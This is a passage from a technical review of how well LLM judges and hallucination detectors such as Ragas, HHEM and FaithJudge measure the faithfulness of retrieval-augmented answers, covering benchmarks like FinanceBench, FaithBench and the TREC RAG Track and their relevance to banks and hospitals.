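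If the user asks only for the 2024 operating margin, the system may answer "15%". A person can easily read this as a claim, because the question supplies the rest of the sentence. But if the LLM extracts no statements from the answer, the score is 0/0, and Ragas returns an error instead of a number.

Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*, ran Ragas on FinanceBench, a set of questions about public companies' financial filings. One question asks for Kraft Heinz's net working capital in the 2015 financial year, and the answer being tested is just "$2850.00". The default version of the faithfulness score failed on 83.5% of the examples, but it rarely failed on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts.

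| Dataset | No score, default Ragas | No score, modified version |
|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (company filings) | 83.5% | 0.0% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on Wikipedia passages) | 58.9% | 0.1% |
| CovidQA (research on COVID-19) | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| RAGTruth (model outputs with human labels) | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Goh and colleagues traced the missing scores to the way Ragas split answers into sentences. Their modified version, RAGAS++, added a full stop to any answer that lacked one and used GPT-4o-mini throughout. It scored every FinanceBench answer but was hardly better than Ragas at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The missing full stops therefore don't explain why Ragas's scores were poor when it did return them.

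The prompt in version 0.3 may handle short answers better. In the Japanese guide's test, a model given this prompt turned the answer "No" to the question "Does water freeze at 100 degrees?" into the full claim that water does not freeze at 100 degrees. It could likewise turn "15%" into a sentence about the operating margin. But the test ran the prompt directly in a model, bypassing the software around it, and one yes-or-no question cannot replace a new run on FinanceBench.

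Missing scores can distort an average. Suppose 835 of 1,000 answers receive no score and the other 165 average 0.90. Dropping the missing scores gives an average of 0.90, while counting them as zero gives about 0.15. Neither is a reliable estimate for all 1,000 answers, because the scored answers are probably the ones written in full sentences. Anyone who reports a Ragas average should also report how many answers were scored.

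### Other detectors on the same filings

Goh and colleagues compared the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen incorrect answer a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. On FinanceBench the best detector was the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which combines an LLM's assessment of the answer with the consistency of several sampled answers and the model's own probabilities. Asking GPT-4o-mini to explain its reasoning and rate its confidence from 1 to 5 also worked to some extent. Most of the other methods barely improved on guessing, including Ragas and G-Eval (in which the LLM first writes its own grading criteria).

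Ragas did better on medical research. It was moderately effective on PubMedQA, and only TLM beat it on CovidQA. Goh and colleagues conclude that it works well for simple questions whose answers a reader could look up, but less well for more complex ones.

The ranking calls for some caution because Goh and colleagues published it for Cleanlab, which sells TLM. Their labels also record correctness rather than faithfulness, so a high faithfulness score for an answer that accurately reports an irrelevant passage would be right but would count against the metric in this test. The AUROC is therefore a less direct measure of how well Ragas detects unsupported claims, though this does not account for the missing scores.

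*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025), a later benchmark, left out Ragas and compared TLM and a GPT-4o-mini judge with three trained detectors, HHEM, Prometheus 2 and Lynx. It used FinanceBench and FinQA, the latter a set of expert-written questions about financial reports that often require arithmetic. For example, one FinQA question requires calculating the yearly interest on $329.897 million of redeemed debt at 6.2%, about $20.454 million. TLM and the GPT-4o-mini judge were the best detectors on both datasets. Sardana suggests that the trained detectors may be worse than a general model at interpreting such complex questions.

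Sardana gave no FinanceBench result for Lynx because its developers had trained it on that dataset. A high Lynx score on FinanceBench in another paper would be weak evidence of how well it handles new filings. The detectors' rankings also changed with the subject. Prometheus was among the best on PubMedQA, but a bank cannot assume that a detector chosen for medical text will work on its financial documents.

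On DROP, where questions require counting and arithmetic, Sardana found only TLM and the GPT-4o-mini judge useful. One version of Ragas checks claims with HHEM, which takes little compute, but this result is a reason not to rely on it for calculated figures. Sardana and Mueller (2025) also published this benchmark on Cleanlab's website, so it has the same commercial interest behind it as the earlier one. GPT-4o-mini was a small, inexpensive model even in 2024, so current models would probably check arithmetic better.

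### When "ambiguous" counts as supported

Two faithfulness scores can follow the same steps and still differ in how they count partial support. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, trained five language models for financial work and tested several of them on questions about financial documents. Their own judge prompt splits an answer into claims, as Ragas does, but gives each claim one of four labels:

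- **Supported** means that the documents clearly back the claim.
- **Contradicted** means that they refute it.
- **Unsupported** means that they contain no matching evidence.
- **Ambiguous** means that the evidence is unclear or supports only part of the claim.

They then define faithfulness as

F = (supported + ambiguous) / all claims.

The hallucination rate in the same prompt is the number of contradicted and unsupported claims divided by the total number of claims. Its numerator excludes ambiguous claims, so the hallucination rate and the faithfulness score always add up to 1. The prompt also asks for a support rate, which counts only clearly supported claims.

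Suppose an answer contains ten claims, of which six are supported, three are ambiguous and one is unsupported. Its faithfulness is 0.90 and its hallucination rate is 0.10, but its support rate is 0.60. Ragas has no ambiguous label, so its score could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90, depending on how the judge labels the three ambiguous claims. One of them might be "Revenue rose 12% because of strong demand in Europe", if the filing gives the increase but not the reason. The unsupported reason could easily mislead an investor, but the whole claim counts as faithful in the 0.90 score.

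One of their examples shows how badly such a judge can underrate a short answer. The question asks for net cash from operating activities in the 2023 financial year. The retrieved text contains two figures, 5,641 and 9,108, without headings showing which year each belongs to. The reference answer is "$5,641 million". The specialised model answered "$5,641" and received a faithfulness score of 0.20. The general model it was built from gave the wrong figure, 9,108, in a full sentence and received 1.00.

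Caillaut and colleagues argue that the two answers deserved the same score, because both figures come from the document and nothing in it identifies the year. They suspect that the judge gives higher scores to full sentences. The score of 0.20 is also odd because their formula can produce it only with at least five claims, and "$5,641" contains one. The perfect score is arguably the more dangerous mistake, because it would give readers no warning that the system had guessed the year.

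The same bias may affect another of their conclusions. The models' answers scored 0.14 to 0.21 higher for faithfulness than the reference answers, which Caillaut and colleagues take as evidence that the references contain more hallucinations. But if many references are as short as "$5,641 million", the judge may have given them lower scores because they are short.

The choice of judge model also matters. Caillaut and colleagues ran the Ragas software with two different judges on the answers from each model:

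| Answering model | Ragas, Qwen2.5-72B judge | Ragas, Qwen3-30B judge | Their own prompt and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Pro Finance 70B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Llama 70B, before financial training | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Qwen Pro Finance 32B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 32B, before financial training | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Changing the judge raised the score of Qwen Pro Finance by 0.11, while financial training changed the Qwen model's score by no more than 0.02 with either Ragas judge. A developer who switched judges between two tests could easily mistake the resulting change in score for an improvement in the system. The study has no human ratings of these answers, so it cannot show which of the three scores is most accurate.

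### Tests with human labels

*FAITH* (2025) has some of the clearest human labels for financial tables. For each of 1,124 spans of text, at least two financial experts judged whether the supplied data was enough to answer it, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The experts agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.905. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

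| Models that called the span answerable | Experts: answerable | Experts: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 276 | 11 |
| Two | 12 | 23 |
| One | 11 | 164 |
| None | 1 | 626 |

When all three models agreed, they were right on 902 of 914 spans (98.7%). When two labeled a span answerable and one did not, the majority was wrong on 23 of 35. Requiring all three to agree is therefore much safer than a majority vote, but it would send 210 spans, nearly a fifth of the total, to a human reviewer.

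These results are weaker evidence about calculation than they seem. Of the 300 answerable spans, 212 needed only a direct lookup, and just 30 belonged to the two categories that combine several variables. The models also had to decide only whether the data was sufficient, so a judge that does this well could still accept a miscalculated margin.

Financial professionals checked LLM judges more directly for CNFinBench, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025). Three of them, each with 5 to 10 years' experience, reviewed a random 10% of the items in 21 tasks, using four judge models. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 and averaged 0.76 for extracting and interpreting facts from financial reports, where the criteria include numerical accuracy. The paper describes each value as the average pairwise kappa "across 3 experts". If that means agreement between the experts themselves,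 the values measure how consistently they applied the criteria, not how well the judges matched them.

*Fin-RATE* (2026) reports higher figures for questions about company filings. Its combined score from several LLM judges agreed with human scores 88.8% to 90.5% of the time, depending on the type of question. The researchers chose each judge's weight to maximise this agreement, so the figures may overstate how well the combined score would match human scores on new questions. Each question also came with an expert reference answer, which makes judging easier than it would be from the filing alone.

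Newer datasets cover conditions that these tests leave out. Domyn (2026), an AI company, built a set of 755 annotated questions and answers from the annual reports of 57 large American companies. It tests whether hallucination detectors still work when they also receive facts, some of them wrong, that software has extracted from the reports. *K-FinHallu* (2026) covers conversations about Korean financial documents and sometimes treats declining to answer as correct. Ragas handles such answers awkwardly. For example, "The report does not give a dividend for 2025" may be true and useful, but no passage states it, so the judge must infer it from what is missing.

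Some financial test sets have no human labels for this task. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) has GPT-4.1 judge each of its financial summaries twice and counts a summary as hallucinated if GPT-4.1 flags it either time. This catches more errors than a single judgment but also raises more false alarms. If each judgment wrongly flagged 10% of faithful summaries, and the mistakes were independent, the combined rule would wrongly flag 19%. A high score against these labels means that a detector tends to agree with GPT-4.1, including where GPT-4.1 is wrong.

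The judge's list of ten error types would still be useful to human raters. It separates wrong numbers from figures attached to the wrong company or period, and includes dropped qualifiers. Reporting sensitivity for each type would show a bank whether a detector that catches invented events also catches a figure from the wrong year.

### What bank supervisors expect of validation

Bank supervisors use "validation" in a stricter sense than most AI papers do. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, asking banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with real outcomes. They expected this work to be done by people who had neither built the model nor depended on it, and they expected banks to validate models bought from vendors too. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation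 Authority also expects independent validation under its statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024.

Neither document mentions LLM judges. Both were written before banks commonly used them, so a bank would need to check what its supervisor has issued since.

By the standards in these documents, a Ragas score could be evidence but would not be sufficient validation on its own. The judge arguably counts as a model that needs validating too, because it turns text into a number the bank uses to make decisions. The bank could have experts label a sample of answers about its own documents, including calculated figures and one-number answers, and measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity against those labels. It would need to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the judge model or the prompt. If the team that built the system also chose the judge and set the pass mark, someone else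 would have to review those choices.

ValidMind, which sells model validation tools, already offers Ragas faithfulness as a ready-made test, so a bank can easily include the score in its records. A supervisor could still reasonably ask how many answers received no score and whether anyone had checked the judge's verdicts against the filings.

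## FaithBench and FaithJudge: detectors on hard cases

Vectara, which makes the HHEM classifier, publishes a leaderboard that uses HHEM to rank language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. The ranking can therefore only be as good as HHEM. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label 750 of the harder summaries and compared HHEM and other detectors with those labels. Most of the detectors did little better than guessing.

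### Choosing the hard summaries

The source passages are short, half of them between 106 and 380 words, and come from older datasets for summarisation and fact-checking. Some are easy to misread. For example, one passage puts a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, next to one about a James Taylor album of the same name, and GPT-4o wrongly wrote that the song appears on the album.

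Ten language models had summarised each passage. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on the summaries (HHEM, two trained detectors from Google, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges) and shortlisted passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then dropped sports reports that their annotators could not follow and passages with stray captions or advertisements, which left 75 passages.

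Eleven annotators, about half graduate students and half machine learning engineers, marked any wording the passage did not support and gave it one of three labels. A summary with no marked wording counts as consistent.

| Label | Meaning | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Contradicts the passage, or adds something neither supported nor known to be true | I ate the pizza | I tossed away the pizza |
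| Benign | Absent from the passage, but true or a reasonable inference | President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | Late by 2 hours 45 minutes | Late by almost 3 hours |

The labelling was difficult even for these annotators, many of whom had published on hallucination detection. Two or three of them labelled each summary independently and then discussed their disagreements. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as low as 0 before the discussion. Afterwards it reached 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but this probably overstates the labels' reliability because the raters were no longer independent once they had discussed the cases.

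Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as errors and the rest as acceptable. Ragas with GPT-4o was the best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. GPT-4o on its own reached 56.2% when asked about the whole summary, and the free version of HHEM reached 52.0%.

The selection explains part of this. Suppose five detectors are each right about 90% of ordinary summaries and make their mistakes independently. All five are right on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the summaries. Removing those lowers each detector's accuracy to (0.90 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 76% from selection alone. Real detectors also tend to fail on the same summaries, so one that took no part in the selection would lose accuracy too, but probably less. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to HHEM and GPT-4o.

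A score of 52% on FaithBench does not estimate accuracy on ordinary summaries, as Bao and colleagues caution. FaithBench also does not collect the worst cases. An error that all five detectors missed caused no disagreement, so it could enter the set only if the detectors disagreed on at least seven other summaries of the same passage.

The test shows that widely used models make errors that widely used detectors miss. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the detector's mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that it had labeled consistent. This is partly because unwanted hallucinations are so common in the set. In a hospital, this is also the most dangerous kind of mistake.

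### Trained detectors and prompted judges

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran a similar range of detectors on FaithBench and three other human-labelled datasets. They used summaries by older models such as BART and T5 from AggreFact, summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 from RAGTruth, and LLM summaries of meetings from TofuEval. They kept only the FaithBench summaries that most annotators had labelled "unwanted" or "consistent", which probably made the test easier.

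The trained detectors differ greatly in size. The free HHEM-2.1-Open has 110 million parameters and scores each pair of source and text from 0 to 1, with low scores indicating a hallucination. AlignScore's larger version has 355 million parameters. The largest MiniCheck model has 7 billion and was trained on synthetic examples written by a larger language model.

| Detector, judging whole summaries | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
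|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

The figures are balanced accuracy in per cent. GPT-4o has the best average of any detector in the comparison, at 77.4%. Among judges given no examples, o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model at its high-effort setting, has the best FaithBench score, at 68.8%. The two models' rows use different prompts. With the prompt used for o3-mini-high, GPT-4o scored 65.9% on FaithBench instead of 62.5%, so a difference of a few points between two judges may come from the wording of the prompt.

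Large general models did best, but specialized training clearly helps small ones. MiniCheck beat general models of about its size by 8 to 15 points on average. Training on data similar to the test set helps less reliably. Vectara had trained HHEM on examples from RAGTruth, but HHEM still reached only 64.4% on RAGTruth's test summaries.

### Whole summaries or single claims

Tamber and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 split the summaries into claims, and ran the detectors on the claims. For the two OpenAI models, they used a prompt adapted from Ragas.

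| Detector | Change in average | Change on FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | +6.9 | +12.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | +1.3 | +14.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | −2.3 | +4.4 |
| o3-mini-high | −2.9 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | +2.8 |

On FaithBench, this moves HHEM from well behind both OpenAI models to second place, with 66.7% against 67.4% for o3-mini-high. GPT-4o still has a higher average than HHEM across the four sets either way.

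Splitting a summary into claims makes a detector stricter if one failed claim is enough to fail the summary. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of supported claims would, if its mistakes were independent, wrongly flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of faithful summaries with ten claims. But splitting also makes the detector more likely to catch a single error that nine accurate statements would otherwise outweigh. This could help HHEM-2.1-Open a lot because it misses so many hallucinations. In *Hallucination Detection*, Vectara's comparison of its free and paid detectors, the free one caught at most 37.7% of the hallucinated summaries in any part of RAGTruth.

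HHEM's jump may have a second cause. Bao and colleagues used HHEM's verdicts on whole summaries to pick the passages, which puts those verdicts in particular at a disadvantage. This cannot be the main explanation, because AlignScore had no part in the selection and gained almost as much.

Splitting a single claim into smaller facts barely changes detectors' average scores. When Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 split such claims in *FaithLens*, no detector's average score moved by more than 0.5 points.

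A detector can also judge a summary correctly but flag the wrong sentence. Ragas with GPT-4o scored highest on whole summaries in Bao and colleagues' test, but its balanced accuracy against human labels for individual sentences was 50.0%, the same as guessing. They counted any sentence Ragas had not checked as passed, so some of the errors come from statements it never extracted. A clinician who receives a low Ragas score should therefore reread the whole answer, not only the flagged statements.

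### Giving the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, gives an LLM judge human-labelled examples. To assess a FaithBench summary, the judge receives the other nine summaries of the same article, with the wording that annotators marked, the labels they gave it and the related parts of the source. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%.

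| Human label | Flagged by FaithJudge | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 67 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 84 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 203 |

Sensitivity is 322 / 396 = 0.813 and specificity is 176 / 203 = 0.867, which average to 0.840. The calculation excludes the 151 questionable and benign summaries. Even on the clear cases, the judge passed nearly one in five of the summaries that contained an unwanted hallucination.

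As Tamber and colleagues added more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms. But the judge must be capable enough to use the examples. GPT-4o rose to 79.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 61%, no better than its best result without examples.

Different models probably make the same mistakes when they summarise the same article. Once an annotator has marked the claim that Disclosure's song is on James Taylor's album as an error, a judge can easily recognise it in another summary. This makes FaithJudge useful for a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same articles. Its ranking of the ten FaithBench models put 6 of the 45 pairs in a different order from the human labels, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard. Ignoring ties, that is a Kendall correlation of 0.73 against 0.29, although the HHEM ranking also drew on many other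 articles.

FaithJudge is far less useful for checking answers about new documents. Before it could assess a summary of a patient's record, clinicians would have to label several other summaries of the same record, and in that time one of them could have checked the new summary directly. The 84.0% figure doesn't show how well a judge would do with labelled examples from other patients.

The method is more practical where many people ask about one document, such as a hospital's dosing guideline or a much-used statute. Results on RAGTruth, which includes answers to questions as well as summaries, offer some support for this. Labelled examples raised the o3-mini-high judge's score on those answers from 81.6% to 85.4%. However, the examples were other answers to the same question, so the result does not show how well the method handles a new question about a familiar document.

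### True but absent from the source

FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries (40%), so it was neither consistently strict nor consistently lenient. In a typical case, the summary called *Finding Dory* a film, while the passage named the title, director and writers but didn't say it was a film. Few readers of a news summary would object to that addition.

In a hospital, the same kind of addition can do harm. Suppose a discharge note lists metformin but no diagnosis, and the summary adds "for type 2 diabetes". The guess is reasonable, but the note doesn't support it even if the patient does have diabetes, because doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. The next clinician may copy the diagnosis into the record as though a doctor had made it.

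General knowledge can also depend on where a case arises. If a police report gives a driver's blood alcohol as 0.07% and the summary adds that the driver was under the legal limit, the addition is true in most US states but false in Utah, where the limit is 0.05%. Either way, the statement isn't in the report, so a lawyer who cites the report for it has a bad citation. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule in September 2026 requiring a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. An addition that is true but missing from the cited page should fail such a check.

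If a hospital counted benign additions as errors, FaithJudge's sensitivity on FaithBench would fall from 0.813 to (322 + 34) / (396 + 84) = 0.742. The ranking of models would also change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, which appeared in 48% of its summaries. It fell to seventh when they also counted questionable and benign ones, which raised the share to 83%.

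Vectara has not treated such additions consistently. Bao and colleagues grouped benign summaries with consistent ones, but Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which introduced a newer detector, gives an example of a hallucination in which a film summary names a director missing from the source. The old detector scored the summary 0.98 and the new one 0.26, which the company presents as an improvement. If the name was right, FaithBench's annotators might well have called it benign. Anyone comparing two hallucination rates needs to know whether each one counts benign additions as hallucinations.

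### Leaderboards and detectors in 2026

Vectara has since rebuilt its leaderboard with about 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields including medicine, law and finance. The prompt forbids models to infer anything or use their own knowledge, so even a benign addition breaks the rules. At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, while more capable models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%. *GauntletScore* reports that by 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%.

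These rates come from HHEM, and Vectara's announcement includes no human labels for the new summaries. If HHEM wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, false alarms could account for nearly all of a 3.3% rate. Some of the higher rates may also reflect benign additions, which more capable models may be more likely to make. A hospital can use the leaderboard to choose models to test, but not to estimate how often a model would add something false to a patient's record.

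Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the version of HHEM that scores the leaderboard, and many of the researchers behind FaithBench and FaithJudge worked there. They still published poor results for the company's own detectors, including 55.3% on FaithBench for a paid version. In Vectara's own comparison, a newer paid version, HHEM-2.3, caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated summaries in each part of RAGTruth, about twice the free version's best result, though a buyer would still want someone else to repeat that test.

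Detectors have improved considerably since the first tests on RAGTruth. According to Vectara's *HHEM v2*, no detector in the original RAGTruth paper scored above 50% on both recall (the share of hallucinations it caught) and precision (the share of its warnings that were correct). Si and colleagues compared newer detectors on RAGTruth and eleven other datasets, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated claims.

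| Detector | RAGTruth | Average of 12 sets |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 83.6 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 76.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 86.9 | 80.7 |
| o3 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens 8B | 86.8 | 86.4 |

Si and colleagues trained the FaithLens detector themselves, and its 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter. Models newer than GPT-5.2 would probably score higher. Cost is a better argument for FaithLens, since checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with it and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. A hospital could also run FaithLens, which has 8 billion parameters, on its own computers, without sending patient records to another company.

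Some test sets are still hard for detectors. On LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard that pools eleven sets of human-labelled claims, the best score for summaries of full-length CNN articles was 76.45 in *GauntletScore*'s comparison, and the next best was 70.1. GPT-5.2 scored 87.9 on CNN summaries in Si and colleagues' test, but they used a different measure and a cleaned version of the data. They chose the cleaned version because 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Flaws this common can hide real differences between good detectors.

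In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) examined such disputed labels. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of news summaries, and two people reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. On SummEval, both models contradicted the original label in 63 of the reviewed cases, and the reviewers sided with the models in 55 of them. On the smaller QAGS-C set, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 such cases.

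Old labels may therefore make current judges look worse than they are, but the review favoured the models. Two of the researchers did the review and read each model's explanation before deciding. When they could not agree, the models' verdicts counted as votes. The reviewers also skipped every case where the models agreed with the original label, so any mistake the models shared with that label stayed in the data. A fairer review would hide the models' answers and include some of the agreed cases. It would also need clinicians for the discharge summaries, because both reviewers were computer scientists.

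## Two large comparisons of LLM judges with human raters

FaithBench consists of summaries chosen because detectors disagreed about them. Developers also need to know how well a judge does on ordinary answers from many systems. In the larger of two comparisons that address this, GPT-4o and trained human assessors gave the same label to just over half of the sentences they checked, but ranked the systems in much the same order. The other comparison tested 54 LLM judges on correctness rather than faithfulness.

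### Checking citations from 45 systems

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of tests of search systems, supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research groups run their systems on the same questions, and NIST's assessors judge the results. The questions for the 2024 RAG Track came from Bing's search logs. The systems answered them from about 113.5 million web passages and cited passages for individual sentences in their answers.

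Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on 45 submissions and 36 topics. GPT-4o and the assessor each read one answer sentence and the first passage it cited, then labelled the passage's support as full, partial or none. Assessors labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch on 22 topics, and 4,165 sentences with GPT-4o's label visible on the other 14.

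Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences. A sentence without a citation therefore lowers recall but not precision. One submission had a precision of 0.698 but a recall of 0.445 because it left many sentences uncited.

These scores differ from faithfulness scores in two ways. A sentence counts as unsupported if only its second citation backs it, and raters have no label for contradiction. If a passage gives a dose of 5 mg and the answer says 50 mg, a rater could reasonably choose "partial support" because the drug is right, and the answer would earn half a point despite a dangerous error.

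### Agreement on single sentences

The table compares the labels when assessors worked from scratch, as percentages of all 6,742 sentences. The four smallest disagreements with an assessor's "full" or "partial" label are calculated from the published label totals.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
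| Partial support | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| No support | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

The labels matched on 56% of sentences (30.4 + 11.9 + 13.7). Chance agreement, calculated from the published totals, is 0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 ≈ 0.339, which gives a kappa of (0.56 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) ≈ 0.33. Thakur and colleagues do not report this kappa. It counts labels that are one step apart as complete disagreement, and giving them half credit raises it to about 0.43, which is still modest.

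When GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed, GPT-4o was usually more lenient. It gave the higher label on 30.8% of sentences and the lower one on 13.2%. It agreed with the assessors on only about 40% of the sentences they marked "no support", and called most of the rest partially supported.

A hospital could use these labels to warn clinicians about poorly supported sentences. If it flagged only "no support", the judge would catch 40% of the sentences that assessors gave that label and flag 7% of the others. If it flagged everything short of full support, the judge would catch 73% of the sentences that assessors considered less than fully supported, but it would also flag about a quarter of the fully supported ones. Both settings produce too many errors for a clinician to rely on the label for an individual sentence.

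### Why the rankings still agree

When Thakur and colleagues averaged the scores for each system, Kendall's correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and the assessors' ranking was above 0.79. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.79 means that about 90% of the pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Each system had about 150 sentences in the from-scratch set. The gap between GPT-4o's score and the assessor's on a single sentence has a standard deviation of about 0.39. If the gaps were independent, the standard deviation of their average over 150 sentences would be 0.39 / √150 ≈ 0.03. GPT-4o's average score was also higher than the assessors' (0.64 against 0.53), but a bias that affects every system equally does not affect rank correlation.

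The bias isn't always the same for every system, though. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe the following year's test, which used longer questions and an open-weight judge, GPT-OSS 120B. They again found high rank correlations for support and consider the judge a reliable substitute for assessors when ranking whole systems. But the judge gave a higher weighted recall than the assessors did to every run they both scored, and the size of the increase varied greatly. One run rose from 0.778 to 0.822, while another rose from 0.484 to 0.793 and moved from 17th place to 6th. Scoring more sentences would not remove this kind of error, because the judge may consistently overrate the way one system writes or cites.

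Among the 20 runs that assessors ranked highest for support, the published scores put 27 of the 190 pairs in the opposite order, a Kendall correlation of about 0.72. That agreement is good enough for choosing a few systems to test further, but a hospital comparing two similar systems would need human ratings.

The top run also shows the risk of ranking systems by support alone. Both the assessors and the judge gave it the best support score, but it covered only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share among the 20 runs that assessors checked by hand for completeness.

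In another 2025 track, on helping readers assess the trustworthiness of news, the LLM judge also agreed with human assessors more closely on systems than on individual items. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.872 for ranking the track's reports. For individual answers, the judge matched the assessors 86.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.50.

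### Who was right when they disagreed

A low kappa can result from the human assessor's errors as well as the LLM judge's. Thakur and colleagues therefore sampled up to 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in total, and had another person label them from scratch.

| How the assessor had worked | Independent rater matched GPT-4o | Independent rater matched assessor |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
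| With GPT-4o's label in view | 52% | 37% |

Some of the assessors' mistakes were oversights. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the assessor chose "no support" even though the passage gave both ages. Assessors also sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew about a topic. GPT-4o made other kinds of mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a sentence or choosing "partial support" because the passage was on a similar theme.

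Thakur and colleagues take the result as evidence that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to human ones. It shows that a single assessor's label is a poor gold standard, but the sample cannot show how accurate GPT-4o is overall, because nobody rechecked the cases where GPT-4o and the assessor agreed. As in Atasoy and colleagues' review of disputed labels, any mistakes the two shared stayed hidden.

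The sampling also makes the kappas hard to interpret. For the sentences that assessors had labelled from scratch, the independent rater's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessor. GPT-4o and the assessor had labelled every sampled sentence differently, so each time the rater agreed with one, it counted as a disagreement with the other. If the sample represents all the disagreements, the rater would match GPT-4o about 9 percentage points more often than the assessor across the full set (0.44 × 0.20), but we can't tell from this how often either was right.

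The result may also depend on the choice of independent rater. In this sample, assessors labelled 47% of the sentences "no support", GPT-4o labelled about half "partial support", and the independent rater labelled half "full support". The rater was even more lenient than GPT-4o, and a stricter one might have agreed with the assessors more often. Using several raters would make the result more convincing.

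Thakur and colleagues also gave the disagreements to Llama 3.1 405B, with the same prompt. On the from-scratch sentences, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The two models probably learned from much of the same text, and both chose "partial support" about half the time, so they may make the same mistakes. Two judges that each miss 30% of unsupported claims would together miss only 9% if their mistakes were independent, but 30% if their mistakes were the same. Shared mistakes would also produce high agreement, so the agreement between the two LLMs is not independent confirmation that either is right.

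### When raters see the judge's label first

Exact agreement rose from 56% to 72% when assessors could see GPT-4o's label. Kappa, calculated the same way from the published totals, rose from 0.33 to about 0.57. Agreement rose most where assessors chose "partial support".

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o matched, from scratch | GPT-4o matched, label in view |
|---|---|---|
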